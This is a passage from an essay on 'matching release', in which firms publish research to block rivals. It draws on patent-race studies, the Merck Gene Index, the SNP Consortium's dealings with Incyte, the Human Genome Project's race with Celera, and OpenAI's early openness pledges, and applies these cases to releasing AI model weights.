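The interviewers also asked 36 of the company professionals about the theory of publishing in a patent race. None knew of a case, and 26 dismissed the idea outright. Nine thought it possible, but eight of those immediately raised objections. The most common objection, from 19 people, was that a company rarely knows how far its competitor has got. Thirteen said that a company with an intermediate result would simply try to patent it.

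These answers are evidence against the models as descriptions of ordinary business. They are weaker evidence that the tactic never happens, since a patent manager has little reason to volunteer that the company sabotaged a competitor. They also do not show that patent races are rare. Thompson and Kuhn developed a way to identify races from data and found that they are common, particularly in information technology. Companies may often be in a race without knowing it, in which case they cannot threaten their rivals.

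Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, used data from 2008 to 2015 to study how US-listed companies responded to a change in patent law. A 2011 reform, which applied to applications filed from March 16, 2013, gave patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. This made slow filers more likely to lose and gave competitors until the filing date to spoil an application by publishing. The researchers counted a company as lagging in a technology if the technology made up an unusually small share of its patents compared with other companies in the field. IBM, for example, lagged in aircraft technology, which made up 0.004 percent of its patents but 9.4 percent of Boeing's.

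After the reform, companies filed fewer patents in the fields where they lagged and were more likely to leave those fields. They also published more scientific papers there, relative to their own stronger fields and to companies that were not behind. The increase in publishing was larger where inventors changed employers more often, which would help companies learn what their competitors were doing. It was also concentrated in companies short of money. Patent examiners then rejected more of the competitors' applications because the inventions were already known or obvious.

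This is the best evidence that publication can block rivals on a meaningful scale, and it partly answers the German interviewees' skepticism. Valentine and colleagues checked that publishing had not already begun to rise in these fields before the reform, and found no effect when they assigned the lagging fields at random 1,000 times. But a small share of patents is only a rough sign that a company is losing a particular race. It is also impossible to tell from the data why anyone published. A company that had given up on patents in a field might let its scientists publish because secrecy no longer mattered.

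The results give little evidence about whether the publications deterred investment. Valentine and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang of drug companies that made clinical trial results public. Competitors became less likely to start new trials in an area when the disclosing company was a leader there, and more likely to when it was behind. This fits the idea that a strong competitor's results discourage rivals. It also suggests that a matcher known to be far behind could attract rivals into a field by publishing.

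Other evidence concerns filed patent applications, which companies can choose to make public early. *Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman) found more early disclosure among companies facing strong competition for customers, but less among those facing strong competition in technology. Early disclosure doesn't endanger the company's own patent, so the company gives up much less than it would by giving research away. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds, in a model, that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their intermediate breakthroughs.

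### From patents to AI models

Lichtman and colleagues distinguish three effects of disclosing research. It shows competitors how far the discloser has progressed, gives them useful information, and changes the value of any future patent. Prior art rules strongly affect only the last of these. AI developers protect their models mainly by keeping the weights private and staying ahead, so a matching release would affect rivals mostly in other ways. It would show what the matcher can do, help everyone else, and end the rival's position as the only supplier.

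Losing that position is different from losing a legal right. A company that fails to get a patent cannot stop others from copying its invention once they work out how it is made. But a company can keep selling its AI model, with the weights private, after someone else has matched it. Some customers may prefer its service or not want to run a model themselves. The company can also become the only supplier again by improving the model, whereas it could never recover the patent on an invention that had become public.

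Matching also requires getting closer to the rival's product than blocking a patent does. Firm B's 5 percent faster chip was enough to block the whole patent on a 10 percent faster chip, but an open AI model that is almost as good as the rival's only lowers the price the rival can charge.

A matcher also cannot publish quietly. Some companies want prior art that no competitor will read, and Henkel and Pangerl heard of publications in a small Danish magazine for farmers and in an unsuitable journal in Kyrgyz. Two companies posted their inventions on a notice board at the factory gate. Such a publication may defeat a patent because the legal test is whether people could have seen it. But an open model reduces a rival's sales only if customers find and use it, and by then other developers and anyone who wants to misuse it can use it too.

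A matcher has an advantage in timing. Preemptive publication has to come before the rival secures its claim to the patent, which is difficult when research is secret. A matching release can come after the rival has reached the capability, or even started selling it, though the rival profits in the meantime.

The slowdown in Bar's model is the hardest result to apply to AI. Publication sets both firms back in that model because a patentable invention must be a certain distance beyond the prior art, and publication advances the prior art. Releasing an AI model brings developers who were behind closer to the frontier and leaves the leader where it was, so it doesn't set anyone's research back.

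The leader's income does fall, because the best free model in jessicata's pricing example plays a role similar to prior art. Each release raises the capability a company needs to charge a given price.

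## Merck, the SNP Consortium and public gene data

In the 1990s, several large drug companies paid for research on human genes and gave the results away, so that smaller biotechnology firms could not own them. The episode is a useful test of matching release because Incyte, one of the firms that sold gene data, reported its revenue and research spending every year, including the years when free data was spreading and the years when its business collapsed.

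### The rush to patent gene fragments

Most genes are stretches of DNA that tell a cell how to make a protein. In 1991 the biologist Craig Venter, then at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), began identifying genes by reading a fragment of each, only a few hundred chemical letters long. He could read almost 100 of these fragments, called expressed sequence tags, in a day, usually without knowing what the genes did. NIH applied for patents on 2,712 fragments and on the genes they came from (Sturdy 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*).

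NIH dropped the applications in 1994, but by then private firms had taken up the method. Venter had left in 1992 to run a research institute whose patent rights went to a new company, Human Genome Sciences. By early 1994 the company had filed for patents on 9,900 sequences, and Incyte claimed to have filed for 40,000 more.

Both firms also sold access to private databases. Eisenberg (1996) reports in *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* that the drug company SmithKline Beecham paid Human Genome Sciences $125 million for three years of exclusive access. Incyte sold cheaper subscriptions to any company that wanted one. Pfizer and Upjohn each agreed to pay $20 million to $25 million, partly for Incyte shares.

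Other drug companies feared that they would need a license for every patented fragment linked to a disease before they could sell a treatment for it. *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (Merges, 2004) describes this danger as an anticommons, in which a resource goes underused because too many owners can each block its use.

### The Merck Gene Index

In September 1994 the drug company Merck announced that it would pay researchers at Washington University in St. Louis to sequence gene fragments and put the sequences in public databases. The first data came out in February 1995. Charles Craig reported for BioWorld that Merck expected the project to process 300,000 sequences in 18 months. By 1998 the Merck Gene Index had published more than 800,000.

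Merck initially provided about $10 million, less than a tenth of what SmithKline Beecham had paid for access to one private database. Washington University already had a sequencing operation built with public money. Because Merck was giving the results away, it also got materials at nominal cost that would have been expensive for a private database.

According to BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994), several genomics firms thought Merck had acted too late and on too small a scale to do much harm to their patent positions.

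At first they seemed to be right. BioWorld's *Incyte gets another gene data base customer* reported that Incyte had about 800,000 partial sequences when it signed its sixth subscriber, and that 75 percent of them were not in public databases. Incyte could also copy every public sequence into its own database, so its customers never had less data than the public. It had joined many fragments into longer sequences, added information about which tissues used each gene, and supplied better software. Eisenberg noted that Incyte had eight subscribers by mid-1996, and that all but the first had signed up after Merck's announcement.

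### The SNP Consortium

A second rush began in 1997 over single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, which are places where one person's DNA differs from another's by a single letter. Researchers hoped to use them as markers to trace the genes behind common diseases and predict how patients would respond to a drug. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories said it would invest up to $45 million in the French firm Genset to build private SNP databases and patent the useful markers. The next year Incyte announced a $200 million division that would look for SNPs in every human gene, as reported in BioWorld's *More 'Players' Due In Pharmacogenetics*.

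The Genset deal alarmed other drug companies, and in April 1999 ten of them formed the SNP Consortium with the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Other members included IBM, Motorola and Bristol-Myers Squibb, which had reportedly been preparing its own private SNP project with two biotechnology firms.

Joining the Consortium cost a company much less than mapping SNPs alone. Morgan (2003), in *The Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Consortium*, an account from inside the Wellcome Trust, reports that the drug company Glaxo had expected to spend $250 million on a map of 150,000 SNPs. The Consortium had a budget of $44 million, or about $3 million per member on average. Merges puts the members' contributions at $45 million or more. The Consortium aimed to publish 300,000 SNPs. By August 2000 it had released 296,990, according to BioCentury's *SNP Consortium releases data set* (2000). It eventually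 posted about 1.8 million.

The companies had a legal reason to publish the map, because sharing it only among themselves might have broken US antitrust law. But they worried that if they posted raw data as it came in, another firm would patent something based on it and sell it back to them.

### Filing first and publishing later

The Consortium therefore delayed publication. *Genomics in the public domain* (Eisenberg, 2000) describes the procedure. When the Consortium identified a batch of SNPs, it filed a patent application describing them. It kept them unpublished for about three months while it mapped them to the genome, then released them to its members and the public at the same time. It gave up the patent by converting the application into a Statutory Invention Registration, which the US patent office published without examination. Under US law, the registration counted as prior art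 from the date of the original application, even though the application was not yet public then.

Firms had to decide which SNPs were worth patenting without knowing which ones the Consortium had already blocked. Suppose the Consortium found an SNP in January and filed its application at once, and a private firm found the same SNP in February. The firm could not see the Consortium's application, so it might pay to file its own and then learn in April that the SNP was already prior art.

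The delay also stopped rivals from using the Consortium's data to complete their own. Eisenberg gives the example of a university and a company that have each sequenced a different part of the same gene. If the university publishes its part, the company can combine the two and apply for a patent on the whole gene, which it could not have done with its own part alone.

This strategy hurt scientists who needed SNPs immediately, because during the delay they could get them only from private collections. The protection was also weaker abroad because, as Merges points out, a registration in other major patent systems blocks later patents only from the date it is published.

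### Why the companies could be expected to publish

Merges calls this kind of spending a "property-preempting investment". A company pays to create something valuable and puts it in the public domain so that nobody, including the company, can own it. Merck and the SNP Consortium paid for the research in order to publish it, unlike companies that publish inventions not worth patenting.

The drug companies' commitment to publish was easy to believe because they did not make their money from gene data. Merck sold patented small-molecule drugs, and none of its products depended on owning a gene sequence. It used sequences as a research tool, whereas Incyte and Human Genome Sciences sold them. Merck also expected academic scientists to use the free data to work out what the genes did, work that Merck was not especially good at. It was confident that it would develop enough of the resulting drugs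 to justify a modest investment. Some observers suspected that Merck also wanted to reduce the value of the databases its competitors had paid for.

Merges's second example is IBM, which invested $1 billion in the free operating system Linux in 2001. IBM sold computers, consulting and business software, all of which needed an operating system. Microsoft controlled the dominant one, Windows, and IBM's earlier attempts to sell a competing system had not ended its dependence on Microsoft. Linux's license prevented contributors from taking the shared code and excluding others from it, so IBM's customers could adopt Linux without worrying that IBM would later exploit them as they feared Microsoft might. Both Merck and IBM were making an input cheaper for themselves, though Merck was trying to keep many small owners from blocking its research and IBM was trying to weaken one powerful company.

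Companies in this position resemble the rival's customers more than its competitors. Merges quotes Eisenberg's published response to Parchomovsky, which makes this point about the SNP Consortium. The drug companies wanted to limit their future costs and had no plans to sell SNPs, so they differed from a firm that publishes because it is losing a patent race.

A matcher that is a customer for the product has less reason to break its promise than one that sells the same product as its rival, because it benefits from a free equivalent even if the rival ignores the threat and keeps investing. People often explain Meta's open AI models in similar terms. But such a matcher may not be a reliable ally for anyone who wants a capability never to be built. It profits when the capability is cheap and plentiful, so it has little reason to want others to stop developing it. Merck officials, for example,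 said that spreading the data quickly would speed up research around the world, and Merck stood to gain if it did.

Customers may also wait for someone else to pay. Merck knew that its competitors would use the Gene Index for free. Merges quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who thought that many firms applied for patents on gene fragments even though they would have preferred all fragments to be public. No firm could safely withdraw its applications while others might still win patents. Merck solved the problem by paying for everyone, while the Consortium's members shared the cost.

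### Fragments and whole genes

Publishing the fragments may not have achieved its legal purpose. Eisenberg wrote in 2000 that they seemed unlikely to block patents on the corresponding full-length genes, citing two federal appeals court decisions from 1993 and 1995. In Parchomovsky's chip example, publishing a modest advance was enough to make a better design unpatentable, but a firm that completed a published fragment's sequence and described what the gene did could probably still get a patent.

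Merck had also started late. The US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, so nobody could tell which of Merck's sequences Human Genome Sciences or Incyte had already claimed. If those firms could show they had been first, they could patent sequences that Merck had since made public and stop others from using them.

Merges was more optimistic, citing a 2002 assessment that the public databases would reduce the number of gene patents. By then the patent office had granted only about 2,000 patents on full-length genes. But firms had kept applying, and the National Academies found that two biotechnology companies alone had filed more than 25,000 DNA-based applications by 2001. Free data may even have encouraged some of these applications, since a firm that waited risked finding its discovery already published.

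### What happened to Incyte

Incyte's research spending grew more than fourfold between 1996 and 2000, though it should have slowed after 1995 if the free data deterred private investment. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from two annual reports Incyte filed with US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2001) and *Form 10-K* (2004).

| Year | Revenue | Research and development spending |
|---|---|---|
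| 1996 | 41.9 | 41.3 |
| 1997 | 90.0 | 72.5 |
| 1998 | 134.8 | 97.2 |
| 1999 | 157.0 | 146.8 |
| 2000 | 194.2 | 192.6 |
| 2001 | 219.3 | 213.3 |
| 2002 | 101.6 | 152.4 |
| 2003 | 47.1 | 116.2 |

From 1996 through 2000, Incyte spent about $550 million on research, roughly 55 times Merck's initial funding for the Gene Index. The SNP Consortium did not slow Incyte down either. Incyte named the Consortium as a competitor and warned investors that public data could make its databases less valuable, but it kept increasing its budget, partly to find more SNPs. In February 2000, ten months after the Consortium began, Incyte raised about $600 million from investors. Its share price rose from a low of about $8 in the previous quarter to more than $140 that quarter, so the investors may have been responding more to the stock market boom than to the prospects for gene data.

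Some of this spending looks like an attempt to escape competition. Incyte told investors that it had to keep expanding its databases and improving its software to remain competitive. Its early customers were paying for what the public databases lacked, so as those databases grew, Incyte had to find more to offer. But demand for gene data was also growing quickly, and Incyte might have expanded just as fast without a free competitor.

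The first signs of trouble came in 1999, when Incyte twice lowered its revenue forecast for the year, from $190 million to no more than $157 million. Lisa Seachrist of BioWorld reported that sales of its main gene database were taking longer to complete than the company had expected. In late 2001 Incyte dropped its custom laboratory products and services to protect its database and patent business, but revenue from databases and related licensing still fell from $174.0 million in 2001 to $47.1 million in 2003.

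In February 2004 Incyte announced that it would close its Palo Alto headquarters and stop developing the databases produced there. It had already begun turning itself into a drug developer, and a growing share of its remaining research budget was going toward drugs, the kind of product that Merck sold. By 2005, according to Sturdy, even the most confident of the SNP Consortium's commercial competitors had decided to release their own SNPs. Commons Based Research's *Biotechnology*, an unfinished draft and so a weaker source, lists Human Genome Sciences among the companies that left the market for basic gene data.

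Free data may have helped to end this business, but Incyte had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. A matcher trying to stop anyone from developing a capability would have failed, because the private databases were built before they stopped being profitable.

### Free data or stricter patents

Patent rules changed during the same years and could explain part of this pattern. In 1995 the US patent office relaxed its test of whether an invention was useful enough to patent. It declared in 1997 that gene fragments were patentable, and in October 1998 it granted Incyte a patent on some. After many objections, it proposed stricter guidelines in December 1999 and adopted them in 2001. These required applicants to show a "substantial" use, and helping researchers find the rest of a gene was no longer enough. Incyte's revenue grew while the rules were loose and fell the year after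 the patent office tightened them.

Free data seems to have hurt Incyte's sales more than stricter patent rules did, because its database customers mostly paid for access. The patent rules made future royalties less likely, but the public databases gave customers another source of the data. Incyte attributed the shrinking market to mergers among drug and biotechnology companies, a weak economy and the public availability of genomic information. It didn't mention patent rules there, although it had listed changes in patent law as a risk in earlier years. The effects are still hard to separate, because customers also paid for licenses to Incyte's patents. And by 2001 the free data included the Human Genome Project's draft of the whole genome, which would have hurt Incyte even if Merck and the Consortium had published nothing.

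The free data also helped change the patent rules. Alan Williamson, the chief architect of the Merck Gene Index, used the project as evidence that drug companies regarded gene fragments as research tools, and argued that a sequence alone was not a patentable invention. Sturdy considers this perhaps the most persuasive of the objections that led the patent office to reconsider. In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the stricter standard when it refused Monsanto a patent on fragments of maize genes whose function was unknown. The drug companies therefore hurt the database firms in two ways, by giving customers a free alternative and by helping to persuade the patent office that fragments should not be private property.

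## The Human Genome Project against Celera

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA. It began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion program, and laboratories in six countries eventually took part. From 1996 its members promised to publish their data almost as soon as they had it. In May 1998 a private company, soon named Celera Genomics, set out to finish the genome first and sell access to it.

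The Project's promise to publish was close to a promise of matching release, except that it did not depend on what a rival did. The public laboratories were producing an equivalent of Celera's product and had committed to giving it away, and everyone in the field knew this.

### The Bermuda rules

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust brought about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda to plan the sequencing. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the rules they agreed on to two biologists, John Sulston of the Sanger Centre, the Trust's sequencing laboratory near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston of Washington University. Under these rules, laboratories would post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online, preferably within a day, and send finished sequences to the public databases immediately. The previous US policy had allowed six months.

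Sulston and Waterston had already released data daily while sequencing a worm, which had helped laboratories catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. The Bermuda group also favored daily release because it made sequences harder to patent. A sequence posted online the day it was produced became prior art before most competitors could claim it, and the laboratory that produced it had hardly any time to file its own application.

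The scientists could not bind their governments, so the promise became credible only as funders adopted it. The Wellcome Trust made daily release a condition of its sequencing grants. NIH told its grantees to publish as rapidly as possible and discouraged them from patenting raw sequences, but it could not forbid such patents because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets grantees patent their results. Germany arranged for its drug companies to see data three months before the public. US officials warned in 1997 that Germany would in effect be leaving the Project, and by early 1998 it had exempted its human sequencing laboratories from the arrangement. Some laboratories were still publishing only once a quarter in 1997, but that delay was short for a project that would take years.

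The funders also watched each other. In 1998, officials at the US Department of Energy, which sponsored the Project alongside NIH, considered working with Celera. The idea collapsed once the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out. A matcher acting alone could more easily make a private deal with its rival.

### Why the rules did not deter Celera

Celera's founders knew the rules well. Craig Venter had attended at least part of the 1996 meeting, and Mark Adams, who helped plan the company, attended another in Bermuda in early 1998. They had objected to the rules in print, arguing that scientists should check their data before releasing it. According to BioWorld, Perkin-Elmer, a maker of laboratory instruments, still said it would invest $200 million over three years to sequence the genome, sell the data and patent some of the genes.

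The public project planned to finish in 2005 and Celera in 2001, so Celera could hope to finish about four years before the free version was complete. The Bermuda rules had public laboratories publish a sequence within a day of producing it, but a customer could still wait years for those laboratories to reach the gene it needed.

Celera also planned to sell things that free sequence data would not replace, such as software and notes on what the genes did. Venter told Congress that it would also study a small number of genes in depth and patent those. To Eisenberg, free raw sequence seemed no more likely to block such patents in the US than Merck's free fragments had been.

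Perkin-Elmer, which funded Celera, could make money from the race itself by supplying sequencing machines to both sides. Celera relied on the company's fast new machines, and the public laboratories soon switched to them too.

Celera would have had even less reason to worry if the Project had given up. At a meeting on May 13, 1998, Venter suggested that the public laboratories leave the human genome to Celera and sequence the mouse instead. A month later, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the private effort made the public one redundant.

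Francis Collins, who led the NIH part of the Project, argued that Celera's shareholders might one day decide to stop giving data away. *The Bermuda Triangle* recounts how the Project's leaders contrasted Celera's proposal to release data every three months with their own daily release, and how this argument helped convince the committee that both efforts should continue. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes Venter's answer to the criticism: "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never."

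A matcher that depends on public money has to be ready to defend its funding. Once a company offers to do the work at its own expense, legislators may see the free version as a waste, even though the company would have no competitor without it.

### The public project speeds up

The Wellcome Trust responded within days. In the Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998), dated May 13, the Trust doubled the share of the genome it would pay to sequence, from one sixth to one third. This added £110 million over seven years and brought its total commitment to £205 million. The Trust also said it was prepared to challenge patents based solely on DNA sequence.

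In March 1999 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of NIH, awarded $81.6 million to three American laboratories. The Wellcome Trust made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the following 12 months. The Project had decided to publish a rough draft before the finished genome. In *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, NHGRI brought the draft's date forward by more than a year and a half.

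| Date of plan | Draft covering most of the genome | Finished genome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None planned | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | December 2001 | 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |

NHGRI attributed the faster schedule to experience from its pilot projects. The economist Heidi Williams notes in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012) that many observers attributed it to Celera. Some acceleration might have happened anyway, since Sulston and Waterston believed before 1998 that the Project could finish early. But the Wellcome Trust's funding increase was clearly a response to Celera. The Trust's announcement criticized the company's plans to delay publication and seek patents, and Wellcome still describes the increase in those terms.

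The Project halved Celera's expected lead, from four years to two, by moving its finish date from 2005 to 2003. The draft could shorten that lead further for most genes. Yet Celera began sequencing human DNA in September 1999, according to BioCentury's *Celera crosses finish line* (2000), six months after the Project announced that 90 percent of the genome would be free by the following spring.

By then Celera had presumably paid for much of its equipment and hired its staff, and it could not recover all of that money by stopping. If the public funders had committed to the faster schedule before May 1998, Perkin-Elmer might have decided differently. A matcher that funds a fast response only after a rival appears has missed its best chance to deter that rival.

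The race also led the public laboratories to put most of their effort into a draft with gaps, rather than the nearly perfect sequence they had aimed for. They could fill the gaps later without harming anyone. But a matcher hurrying to reproduce a dangerous capability might skip safety tests to save time, and that omission would be harder to correct after release.

### The advantage of keeping secrets

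The Human Genome Project's daily publishing also helped Celera. Eisenberg points out that if one side of a race publishes everything and the other keeps its data secret, the secretive side always knows at least as much as the open one.

Suppose a stretch of DNA has ten segments. A public laboratory sequences segments 1 to 5 and publishes them. A company sequences segments 6 to 8 and keeps them secret. The company now has eight segments after paying for three, while the public laboratory has only the five it paid for. If a gene runs across segments 5 and 6, only the company can now complete it and perhaps patent it.

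The advantage can be large even when both sides do the same amount of work. Suppose each has sequenced two thirds of the genome at random. The open side has only its own two thirds, while the secretive side can use both sets of data. It lacks only what both missed, a third of a third, so it has eight ninths of the genome, or about 89 percent. It would have had to do twice as much random sequencing to get that far on its own.

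Celera used the public data. It broke up the whole genome, sequenced the pieces and had computers put them together, and it could add the Project's sequences to its own. By late March 2000, two thirds of the genome was public, according to the Sanger Centre's *Two-thirds of Human Genome Given to Researchers Worldwide* (2000). A week later Venter announced that Celera had finished sequencing one person's DNA and would now put the pieces in order. The Washington Times (2000) reported that Celera would release none of its data until the map was complete.

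Some public scientists resented Celera for counting their data toward its claim to have completed the genome. Celera worried that competitors would repackage and sell its data, so it planned to restrict the use of even its free version. Eisenberg concludes that the Project's openness improved its rivals' position in the race and may have strengthened their patents. The SNP Consortium had reduced this problem by delaying publication.

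The extra money for public sequencing therefore shortened the time Celera would have the genome to itself, but it also reduced the amount of sequencing Celera had to pay for. A matcher can avoid much of this subsidy to its rival by keeping its work private until the trigger, when the rival already has the capability. It would still help the rival if its version contained something the rival had not worked out.

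### The Clinton and Blair statement

On March 14, 2000, US President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair called for raw data on the human genome to be freely available to scientists everywhere. They praised the Project's policy of rapid release and encouraged others to adopt it. They also said that patents and other intellectual property protection for gene-based inventions would help lead to new medicines.

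The statement did not oblige Celera to do anything. At a White House (2000) briefing that day, reporters asked whether the government had any way to make companies comply. Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, answered that the statement was meant only to encourage researchers to share their data and implied no further steps.

Many investors nevertheless thought the two leaders had publicly opposed all patents on human genes, a misunderstanding the White House press secretary had made worse. Maxson Jones and colleagues recount that investors sold biotechnology shares so heavily that the NASDAQ biotechnology index had its second-largest one-day loss up to that time.

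The policy that Clinton and Blair praised was four years old, and investors had kept investing in genomics companies while it was in force. They seem to have feared losing patents more than they feared free data. If so, a government could deter private investment more by threatening companies' legal rights than by promising to publish. However, one day of trading in a volatile market is weak evidence.

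### Two years of exclusive sales

On June 26, 2000, Clinton and Blair joined Collins and Venter to celebrate the first survey of the entire genome (White House, 2000). The two teams published their drafts in February 2001, the public one in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public laboratories completed the genome in April 2003.

Celera had promised all along that it would eventually let scientists see its sequence free of charge. Eisenberg suggests that it wanted scientific credit, which required letting others check its work. The desire for prestige can make companies race harder, but in this case it gave Celera a reason to be more open.

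Celera's draft was only partly open. Anyone could view it on Celera's website or order it on a free DVD, but only after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Academics could use the data for noncommercial research. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a separate license.

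Customers paid these prices even though they knew that the public laboratories would sequence all of Celera's genes by 2003. Venter said that Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up knowing this, and explained, "They didn't want to wait for it." Ten companies paying $10 million a year for two years would have covered the $200 million Perkin-Elmer had planned to invest, leaving aside operating costs. A two-year lag can therefore make an investment worthwhile if customers are in a hurry.

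Williams identifies 1,682 genes in the 2001 draft that only Celera had, only about 6 percent of all known human genes. The public laboratories sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

Celera eventually became a healthcare company that developed and made gene-based products. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (Morgan, 2011) reports that it also deposited its sequence in GenBank, the US public database. It is hard to say how much of this change free data caused, because Celera had planned from the start to do some of its own research and product development. But once the public genome was complete, Celera could no longer charge for being the only source of any gene in its draft.

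Publication thus ended Celera's exclusive profit from the sequence within about two years of the draft, but did not prevent the investment. Celera's entry led the public funders to spend more and move faster, and their data made Celera's work cheaper. The public gained from this because a free draft of the genome arrived years before the original deadline. If the capability had been dangerous, the same response would have produced it sooner and in two places.

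### What happened to the genes Celera held

Williams used the two years of restricted access to study how exclusive control affects later research. Of the genes first sequenced in 2001, 1,682 were held only by Celera and 2,851 had been sequenced by the public laboratories. By 2009, the Celera genes had been the subject of an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, and the public genes of 2.1. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the public ones.

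Celera's genes may have been less promising. Some public laboratories had started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and left less interesting ones for later. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, which made the differences smaller. Williams also followed individual Celera genes over time and found that research on a gene increased in the first year it was freely available.

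A further test compared Celera genes that were publicly sequenced in 2002 with those sequenced in 2003. The two groups had attracted about as much earlier research, so which genes stayed restricted for the extra year was close to random. Once the 2003 genes were free, they attracted as many new publications each year as the 2002 genes, but scientists continued to know less about what they did. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each year of Celera's control.

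Across the tests, Williams estimates that later research and product development fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent. Part of this reduction may be work that scientists moved to other genes rather than abandoned. Williams does not judge whether Celera's entry was good overall, since it may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome.

Research suffered even though Celera was willing to license its data. Williams suggests this was partly because a company with an idea for a test had to reveal the idea to negotiate a license, and Celera could then have developed the test itself. Academics were also unsure what the terms allowed. One told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

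Williams mentions that a government could instead pay a company like Celera to put its genes in the public domain. This would have avoided the delay, but the prospect of payment would encourage rivals to invest.

Gene patents do not seem to have had the same effect as Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable before they were patented, which would have made a simple comparison misleading. After accounting for this in two ways, Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

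One possible explanation is that patents are public, so other researchers can read the sequence and start work, even if they may need a license later. Celera's contracts restricted who could have the data and whom they could share it with. AI companies that keep their models' weights private have similar control, so Celera's genes are probably a better guide than patented ones to what a free equivalent of a private model would do. More people would build on the free model, including any who meant harm.

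## OpenAI's early promise of openness

Public money paid for the open side of the genome race. In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI, a nonprofit that hoped to play a similar role in AI with private donations. It is the nearest precedent in AI for a matcher because it set out to keep up with a stronger private rival, Google, and share what it built. But OpenAI also wanted to get ahead of Google, which a matcher doesn't need to do.

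### What the founders promised

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Altman suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong post, collects this message and many others that came out in later litigation between the founders. According to Quartz (2026), Musk testified that a dispute with Google's co-founder Larry Page prompted him to help found OpenAI.

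OpenAI's public promises were loose. In its launch announcement, which survives in Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish and that it would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." Unlike the Bermuda rules, these documents set no deadline and let OpenAI choose what to publish.

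The founders privately planned for exceptions to openness from the start. Altman wrote in June 2015 that they would keep discussing which work to open-source, and Musk agreed. In November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe and linked to a Slate Star Codex essay on the subject. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever, who led the research, replied that the essay was about a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. The "Open"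 in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup."

On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. If Altman had heard correctly, DeepMind's first response to an open competitor was to spend more on staff.

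### From publishing to selling

OpenAI announced its retreat from openness in its April 2018 charter. It expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and expected sharing safety research to become more important. The same year, it changed the mission statement in its tax filing, removing the wish to share its plans and capabilities openly. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the filings that show this change.

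In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Date | What OpenAI made public | What it kept private |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | The smallest of four versions of GPT-2 | The three larger versions |
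| November 2019 | The largest version of GPT-2 | Its training data |
| 2020 | A paper on GPT-3 | The weights, while customers paid for access |
| March 2023 | A report on GPT-4's abilities | The weights, size, data and training method |
| August 2025 | The weights of two gpt-oss models | The weights of its more capable models |

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote text, in stages because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full version, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, which took about $50,000 worth of computing power. Outsiders could thus match a withheld model in six months, at a cost that a charity could easily have paid. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

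In September 2020 OpenAI announced that it had given Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3. The Mendocino Voice quotes Musk's reaction at the time: "This does seem like the opposite of open." When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety.

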